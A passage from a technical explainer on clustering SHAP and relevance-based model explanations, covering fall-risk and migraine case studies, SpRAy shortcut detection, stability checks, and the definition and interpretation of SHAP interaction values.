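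These two results are compatible because k-means can cut a continuous spread of patients in nearly the same places each time. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues found that seven clusters were more stable than nine, and they describe nine as a clinically useful level of detail, not the one correct number. They also advise treating neighbouring profiles as related rather than as separate clinical groups.

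The table gives the results for the patients who triggered an alert. The last column lists some of the features that contributed most to each cluster.

| Cluster | Patients | Patients who fell | Average predicted risk | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1,466 | 13.8% | 14.6% | Early rehabilitation, CT scan |
| C2 | 760 | 18.8% | 17.6% | Ward movements, CT scan |
| C3 | 3,257 | 16.1% | 16.4% | Supplementary care information, head injury |
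| C4 | 140 | 45.0% | 36.6% | Ward movements, CT scan |
| C5 | 760 | 12.5% | 17.0% | CT scan, earlier falls |
| C6 | 113 | 24.8% | 27.8% | Supplementary care information, CT scan |
| C7 | 657 | 15.4% | 18.4% | Mental and behavioural disorders |
| C8 | 1,394 | 13.6% | 15.2% | Complex treatment, cancer therapy |
| C9 | 592 | 17.1% | 22.5% | Earlier falls, complex treatment |

The share of patients who fell ranged from 12.5% to 45.0% across the nine clusters. Excluding C4 and C6, which together contain 3% of the patients, it ranged from 12.5% to 18.8%.

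Much of the separation comes from predicted risk, since patients with similar SHAP values have similar predictions. The rank correlation between the clusters' average predicted risk and their observed share of falls was 0.783. It dropped to 0.54 without C4 and C6.

The risk score alone can pick out a group with far more falls than any of these clusters. If the hospital raised the alert threshold from 8% to 50%, the study's figures imply that about 430 test patients would still trigger an alert, and 81% of them fell. In C4, the cluster with the highest share of falls, 45% of the 140 patients fell. A hospital that only wants to find the patients most likely to fall should use the score.

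Schulte-Althoff and colleagues compared the SHAP clusters with five groupings based on raw features. The share of falls differed by 32.5 percentage points between the highest and lowest SHAP clusters, compared with 7.0 to 11.1 points for the other groupings. SHAP clustering had the same built-in advantage here as over LIME.

The comparison also left out any cluster with less than 1% of the patients. The next table shows how many patients this removed, calculated from the study's totals.

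| Method | Clusters kept (of 9) | Patients left out | Falls among them | Range in kept clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on SHAP values | 9 | 0 | 0 | 32.5 points |
| K-means on raw features | 8 | 37 | 1 | 8.7 points |
| Gaussian mixture on raw features | 3 | 170 | 61 | 11.1 points |
| Hierarchical (Ward) on raw features | 6 | 39 | 0 | 9.0 points |
| Spectral clustering on raw features | 7 | 121 | 18 | 7.2 points |
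| Principal components, then k-means | 6 | 24 | 0 | 7.0 points |

The Gaussian mixture, which models each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud, lost six of its nine clusters. About 36% of the patients in those six clusters had a fall, so at least one of the six must have had a fall rate at least that high. C4 and C6 made up 1.5% and 1.2% of the patients, just above the size limit. With a different limit, SHAP clustering might still do better, but the gap would be smaller than the published one.

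Clusters C1 and C8 are better evidence that clustering adds information to the score, because they have similar predicted risks (14.6% and 15.2%) and similar fall rates (13.8% and 13.6%) but different main features. Early rehabilitation and physical therapy contributed most to the predictions in C1. In C8, complex treatment contributed most, and radiotherapy and chemotherapy were also among the main features. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues propose that staff check mobility first for patients in C1 and check for effects of treatment, such as fatigue and nerve damage, in C8, whereas a single ranking would give both groups the same list.

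The clusters also show where the score is wrong. In C5 the average predicted risk was 17.0% but only 12.5% of patients fell, and in C9 the figures were 22.5% and 17.1%. Both gaps are more than three times the standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The model seems to overestimate the risk of these patients, many of whom have a record of earlier falls. Across all patients who triggered an alert, the average overestimate is small (17.1% against 15.9%), and it doesn't show which groups are responsible.

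The practical value of the profiles is still uncertain. Ward staff already know which patients are having chemotherapy, so C8 may add little to what they know. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues used published guidelines to match the profiles to preventive measures, but did not test whether this prevents falls. The model also had an advantage it would lack on a ward, because its data included non-fallers' records up to the end of their stay but fallers' records only up to the first fall. A version that used only the first 24 hours of each stay ranked patients correctly about 80% of the time instead of 95%, and its explanations could form different clusters.

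### Clusters of heatmaps

Neither patient study changed a patient's features to see whether the model responded as the clusters suggested. The best-known finding from clustered explanations was checked in this way, but it comes from image classification and is based on a different attribution method.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Researchers now use the name for models that get the right answer from an irrelevant clue.

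SpRAy starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model from its output score. At each layer it divides a unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. The shares that reach the pixels form a heatmap and add up to the score, whereas SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. SpRAy then applies spectral clustering to the heatmaps, linking each one to those most like it and looking for groups in the resulting network. This method can find groups of irregular shape.

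Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. The clusters of heatmaps showed that it had four ways of recognising a horse. One cluster highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two highlighted a source tag in the corner of the photograph, one in upright images and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

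To confirm this, they cut the tag out of horse photographs, which greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasted it onto a photograph of a car, which changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The clusters therefore described something the model really did. Relying on the tag had not lowered the model's accuracy on the test images, because they contained the same tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so SpRAy's contribution was to show how the classifier's strategies were divided across the horse photographs. In a second model, a neural network, SpRAy revealed something they had missed when inspecting heatmaps by hand. The researchers had added padding at the edges of photographs to make them square, and the network was using this padding to recognise aeroplanes, which usually appear against plain blue sky. Changing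 the padding strongly affected the network's output.

An average heatmap, the image equivalent of a feature ranking, can easily miss such strategies. In an example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, individual heatmaps of ships highlight the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, but the average highlights only the centre of the image.

With SpRAy, people still had to look at the clusters and decide what they meant. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to automate more of the search on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs.

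Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how reliably SpRAy finds a shortcut that the researcher already knows about. They trained networks on nine versions of five image datasets, each with a misleading clue. The clues were the brightness of the background, the opacity of a watermark, a person's gender, the colour cast of a hospital's tissue slides, and the size of an ovarian follicle. Eight versions had 1,000 images each, with 10 images in each group where the clue pointed to the wrong label. The follicle data kept their natural, milder imbalance.

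SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine versions. The labels were almost perfect for background brightness, but they were usable for only one of the two watermark versions. Only 20% of the 30 non-smiling faces that SpRAy placed in the strong-watermark group belonged there. Neither gender version gave usable labels.

Even the successful results required a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps. They also tried many settings, especially different network layers from which to take the attributions. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the clue could have found the same groups.

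Correcting a model with poor labels can make it less accurate. For the follicle model, Delzer and Bender used a method that retrains a network to ignore a labelled clue. Average accuracy across the four groups was 72.5% before the correction. It rose to 79.8% with the true labels but fell to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels.

This was a harder test than the original. The source tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs and was either present or absent, while most of Delzer and Bender's clues varied continuously and their smallest groups had 10 images. Their results suggest SpRAy works best when a shortcut is simple and common, so finding no suspicious cluster is weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

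In some of the failures, SpRAy may have grouped images by features the networks did use. It grouped tissue slides by a black bar that covered part of a few images, and it often grouped faces in the gender data by background colour. The networks could have learned to use both features, because the black bar appeared in only one class and the background colour may also have differed between classes. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and did not test whether the networks relied on them.

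## When a cluster reflects the model and when it reflects the data

A model that applies one rule to every input can still produce distinct clusters of SHAP values, so a cluster alone doesn't show that the model applies a different rule to its members.

### How one rule produces several clusters

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j$$

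The interventional value function uses the actual values of the known features and, in effect, the averages $\mu_j$ of the unknown ones:

$$v(S) = b_0 + \sum_{j \in S} b_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} b_j \mu_j$$

When feature $i$ becomes known, its term changes from $b_i \mu_i$ to $b_i x_i$ and every other term stays the same. The change is identical in every order, so it is also the average over orders:

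$$\phi_i = b_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

The averages cancel in a comparison of two instances $x$ and $x'$. The squared distance between their explanations is

$$\sum_i b_i^2 (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In a linear model, the distance between the SHAP values of two instances is the distance between the raw instances after multiplying each column by its coefficient. Clustering the SHAP values therefore means clustering the raw data with rescaled axes.

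Suppose a linear model adds half a point of risk for every year of age. A hospital uses it in a maternity ward, where the patients are about 30, and in an equally large geriatric ward, where they are about 70. The average age is 50, so the SHAP value of age is about −10 in the first ward and +10 in the second. A clustering algorithm will find two groups with a wide gap between them. The model adds half a point per year in both wards, so the gap reflects the data, which contain nobody around 50.

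If the analyst then divides each SHAP column by its standard deviation, even the coefficients disappear. The result is the standardised raw data, except that some signs are flipped, which doesn't affect distances, and any feature with a coefficient of zero is lost.

An additive model allows a curve of any shape, $g_j$, in place of each straight line:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j g_j(x_j) \qquad \phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$$

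The SHAP formula follows by the same steps, and each SHAP value still depends on only one feature. But the curves can create gaps that aren't in the data. Suppose patients' ages range evenly from 20 to 80 and the model adds 10 points for anyone over 50. The SHAP value of age is then either −5 or +5. These two clusters reveal the model's threshold at 50, but the same threshold applies to every patient.

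Clusters can also come from interactions, which make a model respond differently to the same feature value in different people. You can't tell from the number of clusters whether this is happening. The fever-and-cough model that adds 40 points for each symptom produces four separate explanations, and so does the original model, which responds only when both symptoms are present.

A better test is to compare the SHAP values of a feature between members of different clusters who have the same value for that feature. In the model that adds 40 points per symptom, fever has a SHAP value of 20 for every patient who has one. In the original model, it has a SHAP value of 30 if the patient also has a cough and 10 if not. This test requires interventional SHAP values, because conditional values can differ between two such patients just because the features are correlated.

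Clusters from a one-rule model can still be useful, because the rescaling shows which differences matter to the output. In the Alzheimer's data, for example, two groups that differed by a gene variant merged in the SHAP values. Clusters can also show that two groups have a high predicted risk because of different features, even though the model applies the same rule to both, and this may be all a clinician needs.

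### Checks that separate the possibilities

Several checks help to show where a set of clusters comes from.

| Check | Procedure | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | Cluster the same instances by their raw features | High agreement means the groups were already in the data |
| Predicted score | Sort by prediction and cut into the same number of groups | High agreement means the clusters add little to the score |
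| Resampling | Cluster random resamples of the SHAP matrix | Low agreement means the clusters depend on who is in the sample |
| Retraining | Train new models, explain the same instances and cluster again | Low agreement means the clusters belong to one trained model |
| Value function | Switch between interventional and conditional SHAP values | A change means that correlations between features affect the clusters |
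| New data | Assign new instances to the existing clusters | Similar profiles and outcomes mean the groups extend beyond the original sample |

The comparison between SHAP clusters and clusters of the raw values should include every feature the model uses. Low agreement does not prove that the model has several strategies, because the SHAP values of a linear model with very unequal coefficients can also group people quite differently from the standardised raw data. A stricter baseline is an additive surrogate, a model without interactions trained to imitate the original. If the surrogate imitates the original well and its SHAP values form the same clusters, interactions are not needed to explain the clusters.

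Resampling the rows of a finished SHAP matrix tests only the clustering, because the model stays the same. Checking whether the clusters persist when the model changes requires retraining it. Clusters can also be stable without gaps between them, as in the hospital-fall study.

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, describe a procedure that an analyst could adapt for retraining. They repeatedly draw a random sample of the data with replacement, train a model on it, and compute SHAP values for the instances left out. Each sample includes about 63% of the instances. They use the results to rank features, and their simulation shows that a single run can mislead. Only 10 of the 1,000 simulated features carried any signal, and one ordinary SHAP analysis gave no importance to the strongest of them. With 1,000 resampled models, eight of the 10 ranked in the top 12.

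An analyst comparing clusters between retrained models would need to explain the same people each time, so it is simpler to set aside a fixed group. It also helps to first rerun any random parts of the SHAP calculation on one model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes disagreement between reruns of one pipeline on the same instance from disagreement between different models that perform equally well.

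The last four checks in the table test only whether the clusters are dependable, so clusters from a model with a single rule could pass all of them. The additive surrogate and the comparison at equal feature values test whether the model uses separate strategies.

### A worked case: three types of migraine patient

Yang, Deng and colleagues report several of these checks in detail in *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes linking migraine features* (2026). They studied 171 women in Hong Kong with episodic migraine. Their XGBoost model used ten features, including age, household income, blood pressure and the frequency of migraine attacks, to predict the volume of white matter hyperintensities. These are areas of abnormal signal on a brain scan that can indicate damage to small blood vessels or nerve fibres.

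The model explained 22% of the variation in volume between women ($R^2 = 0.221$). This figure is probably too high because Yang and colleagues chose the ten features using data from all the women. When they repeated the selection inside each training set, $R^2$ fell to 0.103. The clusters therefore describe the predictions of a model that leaves most of the variation unexplained.

K-means on the SHAP values gave three clusters. To test their stability, Yang and colleagues clustered 1,000 random resamples and measured the overlap with the original clusters using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of women in both versions of a cluster divided by the number in at least one. The last column shows the approximate overlap between two random groups of the same size, calculated from the cluster sizes.

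| Cluster | Women | Median age | Average volume | Silhouette | Jaccard | Jaccard by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-Dominant | 16 | 57.5 | 0.59 mL | 0.148 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Cumulative Risk | 59 | 62.0 | 2.36 mL | 0.243 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Migraine-Dominant | 96 | 43.0 | 0.85 mL | 0.308 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The Cumulative Risk cluster was fairly stable, with a Jaccard coefficient of 0.77, which means that two versions of equal size share about 87% of their members. The Migraine-Dominant cluster was the least stable, although it contains more than half the women. Its coefficient of 0.58 means that two versions of equal size share 73% of their members, and two random groups of that size would share 56%. This uncertain membership is a problem because Yang and colleagues suggest that long-term migraine prevention might matter most for this group.

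They next checked whether the clusters merely divided the women by age. They reclustered the SHAP values of the 87 women aged 38 to 60. All three types reappeared, and the new grouping agreed closely with the original one (adjusted Rand index 0.92). The clusters therefore don't depend on the youngest and oldest women. But the check reused the same SHAP values, and a one-rule model could pass it too, because women of similar age still differ in how often they have attacks.

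For comparison, Yang and colleagues clustered all the women by raw values. Agreement with the SHAP clusters was close to chance (adjusted Rand index 0.07). A simpler division by median age and median severity agreed more closely with the SHAP clusters (0.29).

The low agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the raw clustering used only four of the model's ten features: age, attack frequency, attack duration and pain intensity. These account for 44% of the total average SHAP magnitude and exclude household income, the second most important feature. Standardising the four features also gave pain intensity as much weight as age, although age's average SHAP magnitude was almost six times as large. The SHAP values of attack frequency levelled off above about five attacks a month, so women with 6 and 12 attacks would be close together in the SHAP values but far apart in the raw data.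 An additive model could produce all of these differences.

Some direct evidence suggests that the model was close to additive. Yang and colleagues computed SHAP interaction values, which measure the part of a prediction credited to two features acting together. The two strongest interactions, age with the volume inside the skull and attack frequency with attack duration, were 8.6% and 13.9% as large as the larger main effect in each pair. Ten features form 45 pairs, so many small interactions could still add up. But most of the clustering probably comes from the model applying similar curves to women with different feature values.

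The explanations of three women, each chosen as typical of her cluster, suggest how the smallest cluster, Age-Dominant, could arise. The Age-Dominant woman had 1 attack a month, which contributed −0.567 to her prediction on a logarithmic scale. The Migraine-Dominant woman had 1.67, which contributed +0.068, and the Cumulative Risk woman had 8.67, which contributed +0.073. Much of the rise in contribution seems to happen between 1 and 1.67 attacks a month. The Age-Dominant cluster had a median of one attack a month, so it may consist largely of women below a single threshold.

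The name "Migraine-Dominant" also overstates the role of migraine in that cluster. The typical woman in it had fewer attacks than the study's median of three a month, and her attack frequency raised the predicted volume by only about 7%.

The article reports no comparison with groups based on the predicted score, although the average volume in one cluster was four times that in another. It also doesn't report clusters from retrained models or new patients. On the published evidence, Yang and colleagues are right to call the three types hypotheses that need testing in other groups, and to say it is unknown whether the types improve on a simple division by age and severity.

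### The same data with different models

One way to find out how much the model contributes is to change the model and keep the data the same. Lin and Fukuyama (2026) did this in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, a study of clusters of instances, by training a decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network on each of three datasets.

The first dataset was the simulation from their earlier work, in which two opposite routes lead to class 3. The three models were 89%, 94% and 96% accurate. UMAP plots of the SHAP values showed the same four main groups for each, which is good evidence that the groups don't depend on one type of model. The decision tree also produced many small clusters. Each cluster matched one of the tree's leaves, the end points where it makes its predictions, so the small ones reflect how a tree divides the data.

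The four groups are real in that they match the four combinations of signs, but the rule that generated the classes does not produce the gaps between them. Under that rule, the exact SHAP value of $x_1$ for the class 1 score is $4x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, which changes smoothly as $x_1$ passes zero. Leaving out the minor features, the exact SHAP values for the class scores would form one continuous surface, with points densest in the middle, where the four groups meet. The gaps must therefore come from the trained models, the scale of the output being explained, or UMAP. A likely cause is that the models learned steep steps, because the class labels change abruptly near zero and hardly at all elsewhere.

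On 25,000 images of handwritten digits, the most accurate model's SHAP values formed some of the least distinct clusters. That model, a neural network, was 98% accurate, but its SHAP values formed separate clusters only for 5, 7, 8 and 9. XGBoost was 96% accurate, and its SHAP values clustered by digit. Lin and Fukuyama explain that this kind of neural network recognises strokes wherever they occur, whereas SHAP assigns values to individual pixels. The same stroke can cover different pixels in two images, so their SHAP values can be far apart. A model can therefore distinguish groups reliably even if its SHAP values don't form clusters.

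The two models' SHAP values differed most clearly on the Alzheimer's data. The values from XGBoost split into many subgroups within each diagnosis. Those from the neural network showed a separate cluster of cognitively normal people and a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease. When Lin and Fukuyama coloured the network's plot by the XGBoost clusters, members of the same cluster were still close together, but there were no longer gaps between the clusters.

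One study of 2,422 patients concludes that XGBoost is well suited to finding subgroups because its tree structure encourages clustering. That tendency is also a reason for caution, since some of the gaps between clusters may come from the trees rather than the patients. The models compared were also trained on different data. The neural network could not handle missing data, so it used only the 737 patients with complete records, while the tree models used all 2,422. Some of the XGBoost subgroups could therefore reflect which measurements were missing.

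The number of clusters was not stable even for XGBoost. Lin and Fukuyama's 2025 analysis of the same patients produced seven clusters, three of them mainly Alzheimer's patients. The 2026 analysis produced eight, with two for Alzheimer's. Both analyses showed a contrast between Alzheimer's clusters that relied on different cognitive tests, which makes that contrast more credible than any particular number of clusters.

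### Clusters of models and unstable rankings

Other studies compare the explanations of many trained models. They show how much an explanation can change between models with nearly the same accuracy, though they don't cluster patients.

In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using gene activity, with 100 models for each of 100 splits of the data into training and test sets. Within a split, the models differed only in how strongly training penalised large coefficients. Bensmail averaged each model's attributions over the same 200 test patients, then clustered the models by these averages.

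The strongly and weakly penalised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but their top-ranked genes were different. HMGCS2 ranked in the top 50 for the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, but never for the weakly penalised ones.

K-means always split the models into two groups when it used LIME attributions. With SHAP, the number ranged from two to six, and the average silhouette scores for three, four and five groups were almost equal. Bensmail therefore describes the models as changing gradually with the strength of the penalty instead of forming separate types. When the labels were shuffled, so that there was nothing real to learn, the same procedure still found two groups on average. An analyst could also use shuffled labels to check clusters of patients.

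Bensmail also compared the attribution groups with groups based on the models' predictions. The adjusted Rand index was 0.011, but this low value mostly reflects the lack of groups in the predictions, so it is weak evidence that the predictions conceal distinct kinds of explanation. In 97 of the 100 divisions the predictions formed a single group, and the index is always zero when one grouping has a single group and the other has several.

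A second experiment separated the effect of the model from that of the patients. Bensmail rebuilt a published method for predicting radiation resistance from gene activity in 915 tumour samples, then trained it on 20 random samples of the data. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between lists of the 50 most important genes, with predictions explained for 40 patients each time.

| Comparison | Overlap |
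|---|---|
| Same model, different patients | 0.887 |
| Different models, same patients | 0.108 |
| Different models, different patients | 0.099 |

Almost all of the disagreement came from retraining. An overlap of 0.1 means that two models shared about nine of their 50 genes. This is an extreme case, with 22,835 genes and only 915 samples, but it shows why resampling patients under one model can make an explanation look more stable than it is. Different attributions also don't prove that the models work differently. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) makes this point about models that give the same prediction for the same input.

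Correlated features are one common reason for such disagreement. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely on the first and another on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on feature rankings in this situation. They consider three properties:

- A *faithful* ranking places feature A above feature B whenever the model gives A more importance.
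- A *stable* ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- A *complete* ranking decides the order of every pair.

To prove this, suppose one model gives A more importance and another gives B more. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say A, and a stable ranking must then put A first for both models. That ranking is not faithful to the second model, so no ranking can be faithful, complete and stable.

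The result follows almost immediately from the assumption that such a pair of models exists, so its practical importance depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking. In a preprint, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They consider this a low estimate because their survey had limited power to detect instability, but the figure describes only those datasets. They recommend averaging importance over at least 25 models and reporting ties between features that can't be separated. Switching to conditional SHAP values does not remove the problem when the correlated features have equal causal effects.

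Clusters can stay the same even when feature rankings change. Suppose a dataset contains the same feature twice. One linear model uses only the first copy, with a coefficient of 1, and another uses only the second, with the same coefficient. The interventional SHAP values for the two copies are $(x-\mu, 0)$ in the first model and $(0, x-\mu)$ in the second. The ranking of the copies reverses, but the distance between any two people's SHAP values is $|x - x'|$ in both models, so the clusters are identical.

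If a third model gives each copy a coefficient of 0.5, its predictions stay the same, but the distance shrinks to $|x - x'|/\sqrt{2}$. The shared information then has less weight relative to the other features, and people can move between clusters. An analyst therefore can't use the 68% figure to judge how often clusters would change, and a retraining check has to compare the clusters themselves.

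## SHAP interaction values for pairs of features

Clusters group people with similar explanations, but they don't measure how a model combines its features. In the original fever-and-cough model, the SHAP value of a fever is 30 with a cough and 10 without one. The two features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. With only two features, the cause of the difference is obvious. The mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues has 79 features, which form 3,081 pairs, so an analyst needs a number for each pair to see which ones interact.

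Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a person's risk is 1%, either of two exposures doubles it to 2%, and both together raise it to 4%. In percentage points, the exposures interact, because the second adds 2 points if the first is present and only 1 point if it isn't. On a logarithmic scale, each exposure adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, so they don't interact. An interaction value is therefore specific to the output the analyst chose to explain, such as a probability or its log-odds.

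### The formula

Lundberg and colleagues introduced SHAP interaction values in 2018 by applying an existing formula from game theory, the Shapley interaction index, to a model's value function. Its core term for features $i$ and $j$ is

$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = \left[ v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) \right] - \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

where $S$ is a set of other features that are already known. The first bracket is the effect of learning $i$ when $j$ is known. The second is the effect of learning $i$ when $j$ is unknown. If $j$ makes no difference to the effect of $i$, the brackets are equal and the term is zero. Swapping $i$ and $j$ gives the same result.

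The SHAP interaction value is half of the weighted average of this term over every possible $S$:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{S} w(S)\, \nabla_{ij}(S), \qquad w(S) = \frac{(M-2-|S|)!\;|S|!}{(M-1)!}$$

The weights $w(S)$ add up to 1. To see where they come from, we can treat $i$ and $j$ as a single item, so there are $M-1$ items to order. Of the $(M-1)!$ possible orders, $(M-2-|S|)!\;|S|!$ have exactly the features in $S$ before the pair.

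The factor of one half splits the interaction equally between the two features, so $\Phi_{ij} = \Phi_{ji}$ and the total interaction is their sum. Some papers, such as *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), leave this factor out, so their values are twice as large as SHAP interaction values for the same model. Anyone comparing values from two papers needs to check which definition each one uses.

The main effect of a feature is what remains of its SHAP value after subtracting its share of every interaction:

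$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}$$

For each prediction, the main effects and interaction values form a symmetric matrix, with the main effects on the diagonal. Row $i$ adds up to the SHAP value of feature $i$, so the whole matrix adds up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

### The fever-and-cough matrix

With two features, $S$ can only be the empty set, so each interaction value is half of the core term. For the patient with both symptoms, fever raises the expected output from 40 to 80 when the cough is known and from 20 to 40 when it isn't. The core term is $40 - 20 = 20$, so each interaction entry is 10. Each symptom has a SHAP value of 30, which leaves a main effect of 20. The matrix is

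$$\begin{pmatrix} 20 & 10 \\ 10 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its four entries add up to 60, the difference between the prediction of 80 and the average of 20.

For the patient with only a fever, the output is 0 when the cough is known to be absent, so the fever has no effect. When the cough is unknown, the fever raises the expected output by 20. The core term is therefore $0 - 20 = -20$, and each interaction entry is half of this, −10. Subtracting −10 from the SHAP values of 10 and −30 gives main effects of 20 for the fever and −20 for the absence of a cough. The same calculation applies to the other two patients.

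| Patient | Core term | Each interaction entry | Main effect of fever | Main effect of cough | Sum of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Fever only | −20 | −10 | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Cough only | −20 | −10 | −20 | 20 | −20 |
| Neither | 20 | 10 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

The main effect of a symptom is always 20 if the patient has it and −20 if not. Only the interaction depends on the combination of symptoms, and it changes sign when either symptom changes.

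The model that adds 40 points for each symptom has the same main effects, 20 and −20, but all its interaction values are zero. The bar charts of average SHAP magnitude were identical for these two models, but a bar chart of average interaction magnitude would have a height of 0 for this model and 10 for the other.

### Spread in a dependence plot

A SHAP dependence plot shows one feature across many instances. Each dot is one instance, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the model is additive and the SHAP values are interventional, all instances with the same feature value get the same SHAP value, so the dots form a single curve. Interactions between that feature and others spread the dots out vertically.

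In the fever-and-cough model, the dots for patients with a fever are at 30 and 10, and the dots for patients without one are at −10 and −30. Subtracting each patient's interaction entry moves the first pair to 20 and the second pair to −20, which removes the spread within each group.

With more features, an analyst can colour the dots by a second feature to guess what causes the spread. If the colours form layers, that feature is a candidate. But it may only be correlated with the feature that interacts, so the analyst should compute the interaction values and subtract them. If the spread mostly disappears, the guess was right. Subtracting all of a feature's pairwise interactions can still leave some spread, because the model may combine three or more features at once.

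### Interactions in two medical models

Lundberg and colleagues first used SHAP interaction values in 2018, on a survival model trained on 9,932 people from a US health survey. The SHAP values of systolic blood pressure varied widely among people with the same reading. Plotting only the main effect removed nearly all of this spread, and most of the removed spread came from the interaction with age.

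The larger mortality model from 2019 showed the same pattern. Its output is a log hazard, the logarithm of a relative death rate. Among people with a reading of 180 mmHg, the SHAP value of blood pressure ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, which corresponds to multiplying the death rate by about 1.2 to 1.8. Lundberg and colleagues found that age explained most of this range, with high blood pressure adding more to the log hazard of younger people. A partial dependence plot omits this variation because it shows only the average output at each blood pressure.

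The finding holds for relative risk but can reverse for absolute risk. If a younger person's death rate is 1 unit before accounting for blood pressure and an older person's is 4 units, multiplying the first by 1.8 adds 0.8 units, and multiplying the second by 1.2 adds about the same. With a larger age gap, the same blood pressure reading would add more deaths among older people, even though its SHAP value is three times as large for younger people.

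The mortality model also had an interaction between sex and age. Men had a log hazard about 0.6 higher than women, about the same increase as seven extra years of age. The summary plot showed that being male always raised the predicted risk, but not how this effect changed with age. Plotting the interaction value against age showed that the gap between men and women was widest at around 60. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that men's higher rate of death from heart disease near that age could explain this.

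In the kidney disease model, white blood cell count interacted with blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. A high white cell count raised the predicted risk more when urea nitrogen was also high. White blood cells increase with inflammation, so Lundberg and colleagues see this as support for the idea that inflammation speeds up the loss of kidney function in patients with high urea nitrogen.

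All three findings describe what the models learned, not causes in patients, because nobody in these studies changed a person's blood pressure or white cell count and measured the effect. For example, people who reach old age with high blood pressure may be unusually resistant to its effects, which would make it look less dangerous in old people. An acute illness could raise both white cells and urea nitrogen and also damage the kidneys. The interaction values are useful for choosing which explanations to investigate, but they don't show which one is correct.

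### The meaning of the sign

A positive interaction value means that two feature values together give a higher output than their separate effects would add up to, and a negative value means that they give a lower one. Many authors infer more from the sign. *TN-SHAP-G* treats a positive value as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. According to *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025), the sign shows whether features amplify or diminish each other's effects. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) uses a related measure and describes negative interactions as regulatory or suppressive.

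These readings are correct for the patient with both symptoms, but not in general. For the patient with neither symptom, knowing that the patient has no fever is enough to lower the expected output to 0, and so is knowing that the patient has no cough. The two absences are redundant, since once one is known the other adds nothing, yet their interaction value is positive.

The interaction value is negative for the patient with only a fever, even though the fever strengthens the effect of the missing cough. The missing cough lowers the expected output by 20 when the fever is unknown and by 40 when it is known. The effect of the fever, however, is weaker when the cough is known to be missing.

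Comparing the interaction value with the feature's own main effect is more reliable. The other feature strengthens the effect if the two values have the same sign, and weakens or reverses it if they have opposite signs.

The same problem arises in credit scoring. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) subtracts the evidence lost by removing a fact from that fact's Shapley share. If two records report the same missed payment, each gets half of the total evidence $W$, but removing either one leaves the total unchanged, so the difference is $W/2$. If two facts are informative only in combination, each also gets half, but removing either one removes all the evidence, so the difference is $-W/2$. $W$ is negative for an applicant with a good record and positive for one with a bad record, so a negative difference can mean redundancy for the first applicant and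 synergy for the second.

The sign also depends on the people used as a reference. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that if a model contains the term $c\,x_i x_j$ and the features are independent, the expected interaction is

$$c\,(x_i - \mu_i)(x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the averages in the reference data. The fever-and-cough model is the case $c = 80$ with both averages at 0.5, which gives the core terms of 20 and −20. Now suppose a model multiplies age by blood pressure, with a positive $c$, and we explain a 50-year-old with a reading of 150. If the reference group has an average age of 40 and an average reading of 130, the interaction is positive. If its average age is 60, the interaction is negative, although neither the model nor the patient has changed.

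The interaction value also depends on the value function. In the example where fever and cough always occur together and the model uses only fever, the interventional interaction is zero. The conditional interaction for a sick patient is $80 - 80 - 80 + 40 = -40$. It is negative entirely because of the correlation in the data, which means the second symptom adds no information once the first is known.

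### Substitution and switching off

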